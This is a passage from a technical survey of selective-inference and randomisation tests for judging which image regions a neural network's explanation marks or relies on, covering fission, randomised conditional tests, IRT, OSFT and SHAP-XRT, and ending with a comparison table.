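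Fission is also sensitive to errors in the noise variance. If the true standard deviation is 1 but the analyst uses 0.8, the covariance of U and V is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 per pixel, so some of the noise that influenced the selection reappears in the test. With 196 pixels of pure noise, a rule that marks every pixel above zero, and γ = 1, fission at the 5% level then rejects about 77% of true null hypotheses. By a similar calculation, the exact test rejects about 15%. If the analyst overestimates the noise, U and V are negatively correlated, and fission can reject because the marked pixels look too dark.

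### Using the original image for the test

Fission uses U only to choose the region. In 2018, Tian and Taylor proposed recovering the remaining information in U by choosing the hypothesis from a noisy copy of the data and testing it on the original data, conditional on the choice. Neufeld and colleagues call this randomised conditional selective inference.

For a ReLU network this takes only a small change to the exact method. We hold fixed the remainder of X and the corresponding remainder of W. The noisy image U then lies on a search line of its own, at the position T + γηᵀW. Parametric programming along this line finds the set of positions where the network marks M, which is a union of intervals [l, u]. If the test statistic of the original image is z, the probability that U falls in this set is

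π(z) = Σ [Φ((u − z)/(γ√v)) − Φ((l − z)/(γ√v))], summed over the intervals.

Under the null hypothesis, the density of T given the selection is proportional to exp(−z²/2v) π(z). The exact test weights each z by either 0 or 1, whereas here the weight π(z) changes gradually between 0 and 1.

In the two-pixel example with γ = 1, the randomised p-value is 0.026, compared with 0.035 for the exact test. The randomised p-value is the same for every draw of W for which the network still marks only pixel 1. If the true brightness of pixel 1 is 3, the randomised test rejects in 84% of the cases where the network marks only that pixel. The network marks only pixel 1 and the test rejects in about 59% of all images, compared with 40% for fission with the same γ and 65% for the exact test.

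The calculation doesn't need the network's weights if a program can find the intervals by running the network at many points on the line. The program could use an adaptive grid for a transformer, as Shiraishi and colleagues do without randomisation. If the grid misses a short interval, π(z) changes only slightly, so the p-value should usually be more stable than it would be without randomisation. A program could instead generate complete noisy images and keep those that give the same region, but Neufeld and colleagues describe such Monte Carlo methods as typically quite inefficient.

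### How the methods compare on the same data

Neufeld and colleagues compared several of these methods on regression trees, which divide observations into groups with similar outcomes. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 200 observations at each of three signal strengths. All the methods that account for selection reached the intended 90% coverage. Conditioning on a choice made with the full data gave the most accurate groups, but its confidence intervals were sometimes extremely wide when the signal was weak. When the signal was strong, its median interval was shorter than thinning's. When the groups were equally accurate, randomised conditional inference gave shorter intervals than thinning.

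Neufeld and colleagues also tested 1,000 genes for differences between clusters of blood cells. In cells of a single type, where few differences should exist, thinning gave too many small p-values, probably because the gene counts did not follow the assumed distribution. A conditional test gave p-values reasonably close to uniform, but this result depended heavily on how the researchers had assembled the data. In a mixture of two cell types, the conditional test found 686 genes with p-values below 0.01, while two versions of thinning found 714 and 693. The researchers could not tell whether thinning found more genes because it had more power or because it produced more false positives.

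### A difference in the image and use by the network

Apart from the permutation test, all the tests so far check whether a region's true brightness differs from that of a comparison. None of them checks whether the network relied on the region, and the two questions can have different answers.

A region can differ from its surroundings without affecting the output. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, describe a photograph of two impalas that a network classifies correctly. When they replaced the impala on the right with a plausible background, the predicted probability of "impala" fell sharply. Replacing the one on the left had almost no effect, although LIME, an explanation method, had picked out only the left one. A network could behave like this if its score were the larger of two detector outputs, say 5 for the right impala and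 4 for the left. Removing the left impala would leave the score at 5. A test of brightness could still correctly show that the left impala differs from the grass.

The striped texture from earlier is an example of the opposite mismatch. A network can rely entirely on a striped patch, but if the patch is on average as bright as the rest of the image, the null hypothesis of the background comparison is true.

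There is also evidence that what people consider important differs from what a classifier uses. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) compares regions marked by experts with regions whose removal lowers the score of a ResNet-50 classifier. Some predicted regions matched the experts' choices less well but lowered the score more when removed.

### Testing whether the network relied on a region

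Burns and colleagues replace the content of a region with random content from a model that fills in missing parts of an image. Their null hypothesis is that the original content gives an output no higher than such replacements tend to give. In the interpretability randomisation test (IRT), a program draws K replacements, runs the network on each, and computes

p = (1 + number of replacements with an output at least as high as the original) / (K + 1).

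The network is deterministic, so the randomness comes from the replacement content, and the test doesn't need a Gaussian noise model. With K replacements, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 replacements. A Bonferroni correction for 100 regions raises this minimum to 1,999 per region, or about 200,000 in total.

To save computation, Burns and colleagues also propose the one-shot feature test (OSFT), which uses one replacement per region and records how much the output falls. If a region is unimportant, the output is as likely to rise as to fall, so the number of large rises estimates how many large falls are due to chance. The test uses this estimate to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of unimportant regions among those it selects. The guarantee requires the results for different regions to be independent. In simulations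 with a target of 20%, the observed rate for one-sided and two-sided versions was between 0.6% and 21%. On 50 ImageNet photographs, the OSFT selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn regions.

The main weakness is the quality of the replacements. In one photograph of an airship, replacing the airship reduced the predicted probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.05, as it should. But replacing a patch of empty sky also reduced it, to 0.81, because the filling model's replacement was unrealistic. The OSFT selected both regions.

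Miwa and colleagues also object that a person or an object detector chose the candidate regions by looking at the image being tested. If someone picks a region because its content is striking, that content is no longer comparable with a random replacement, even if the method corrects for the number of regions tested. The analyst could avoid this by dividing every image into the same grid of squares. But if the hypothesis concerns a salient region, whose shape depends on the image, the IRT p-value has the same selection problem as the naive p-value.

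*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) lets the analyst choose which other parts of the image stay the same during the test. The test keeps a set C of features at their observed values, draws all the others at random given C, and checks whether also fixing feature j changes the distribution of the output. The IRT corresponds to the case where C contains everything except j. In the detector example, fixing the left impala has no effect if C includes the right one, but it can raise the score to 4 if C contains only the background. Both answers are correct, so a claim that the network relied on a region is incomplete unless it specifies C.

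Teneggi and colleagues also show that a Shapley value is a poor guide to statistical significance. A Shapley value, a common measure of a feature's importance, averages the change in output from adding the feature over all possible sets C. For an output between 0 and 1, their bound guarantees an expected p-value below 0.05 only if the average change for a given set C exceeds 0.95. A change of 0.4 could be large in practice, but it would not determine whether the test result is significant.

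### More recent tests and what they assume

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) tests whether concepts that people can name matter to a fixed classifier, over a whole population or for a single image. It uses sequential tests, in which evidence accumulates as bets against the null hypothesis succeed. The conditional versions sample some features or concepts given others, using distributions estimated from data.

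Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, combines randomisation with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, to test whether a feature carries information about the real outcome beyond what the other features provide. The test can find a feature significant even if a particular network ignores it. Replacing the real outcome with the network's output would not solve this problem. As Burns and colleagues explain, almost any change to an input changes a neural network's output slightly, so the null hypothesis would nearly always be false. Salem's p-values are valid for finite samples, but only if the test uses the correct distribution of each feature given the others. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) proves control of the false discovery rate only in the limit of large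 samples.

For images, recent work has mostly improved the replacements rather than the tests. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) fills regions with an image generator, because a blurred object can remain recognisable and a patch of solid colour can add a misleading cue. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compares four image generators for explaining a seal detector. Two often gave unrealistic or incomplete results, a third was inconsistent, and the researchers chose the fourth by eye.

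Repeating the experiment with a different generator is a useful check. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) does this for 1,306 images with an object removed, and its main findings remain the same. Agreement between two generators makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of one of them, but both could still produce content unlike the network's training images.

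The table compares the methods by the claim they test, their assumptions, their power and their computing cost.

| Method | Claim tested | Main assumptions | Power | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact selective test | the marked region differs from its comparison | Gaussian noise with known covariance, piecewise affine network | high unless the truncation region is short | one pass per interval |
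| Bonferroni | same | Gaussian noise with known covariance | very low | one run |
| permutation of pixels | the pixels are not in random order | all orders equally likely under the null hypothesis | low if a few bright pixels carry the signal | one run per shuffle |
| fission or thinning | the region marked in a noisier copy differs from its comparison | Gaussian noise with known covariance | depends on γ | one run |
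| randomised selective test | same as fission | same as fission | higher than fission for the same γ | one pass per interval, or a grid |
| IRT and OSFT (Burns and colleagues) | the region's content raises the output | realistic replacements, regions chosen without looking at the image | depends on the replacements | many replacements per region (IRT) or one (OSFT) |
| SHAP-XRT (Teneggi and colleagues) | a feature raises the output when set C is fixed | correct conditional distribution of the features | depends on C | many draws per feature and set |
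| conditional randomisation with TabPFN (Salem) | a feature carries extra information about the real outcome | correct conditional distribution of the feature | depends on how well TabPFN predicts | many draws per feature |
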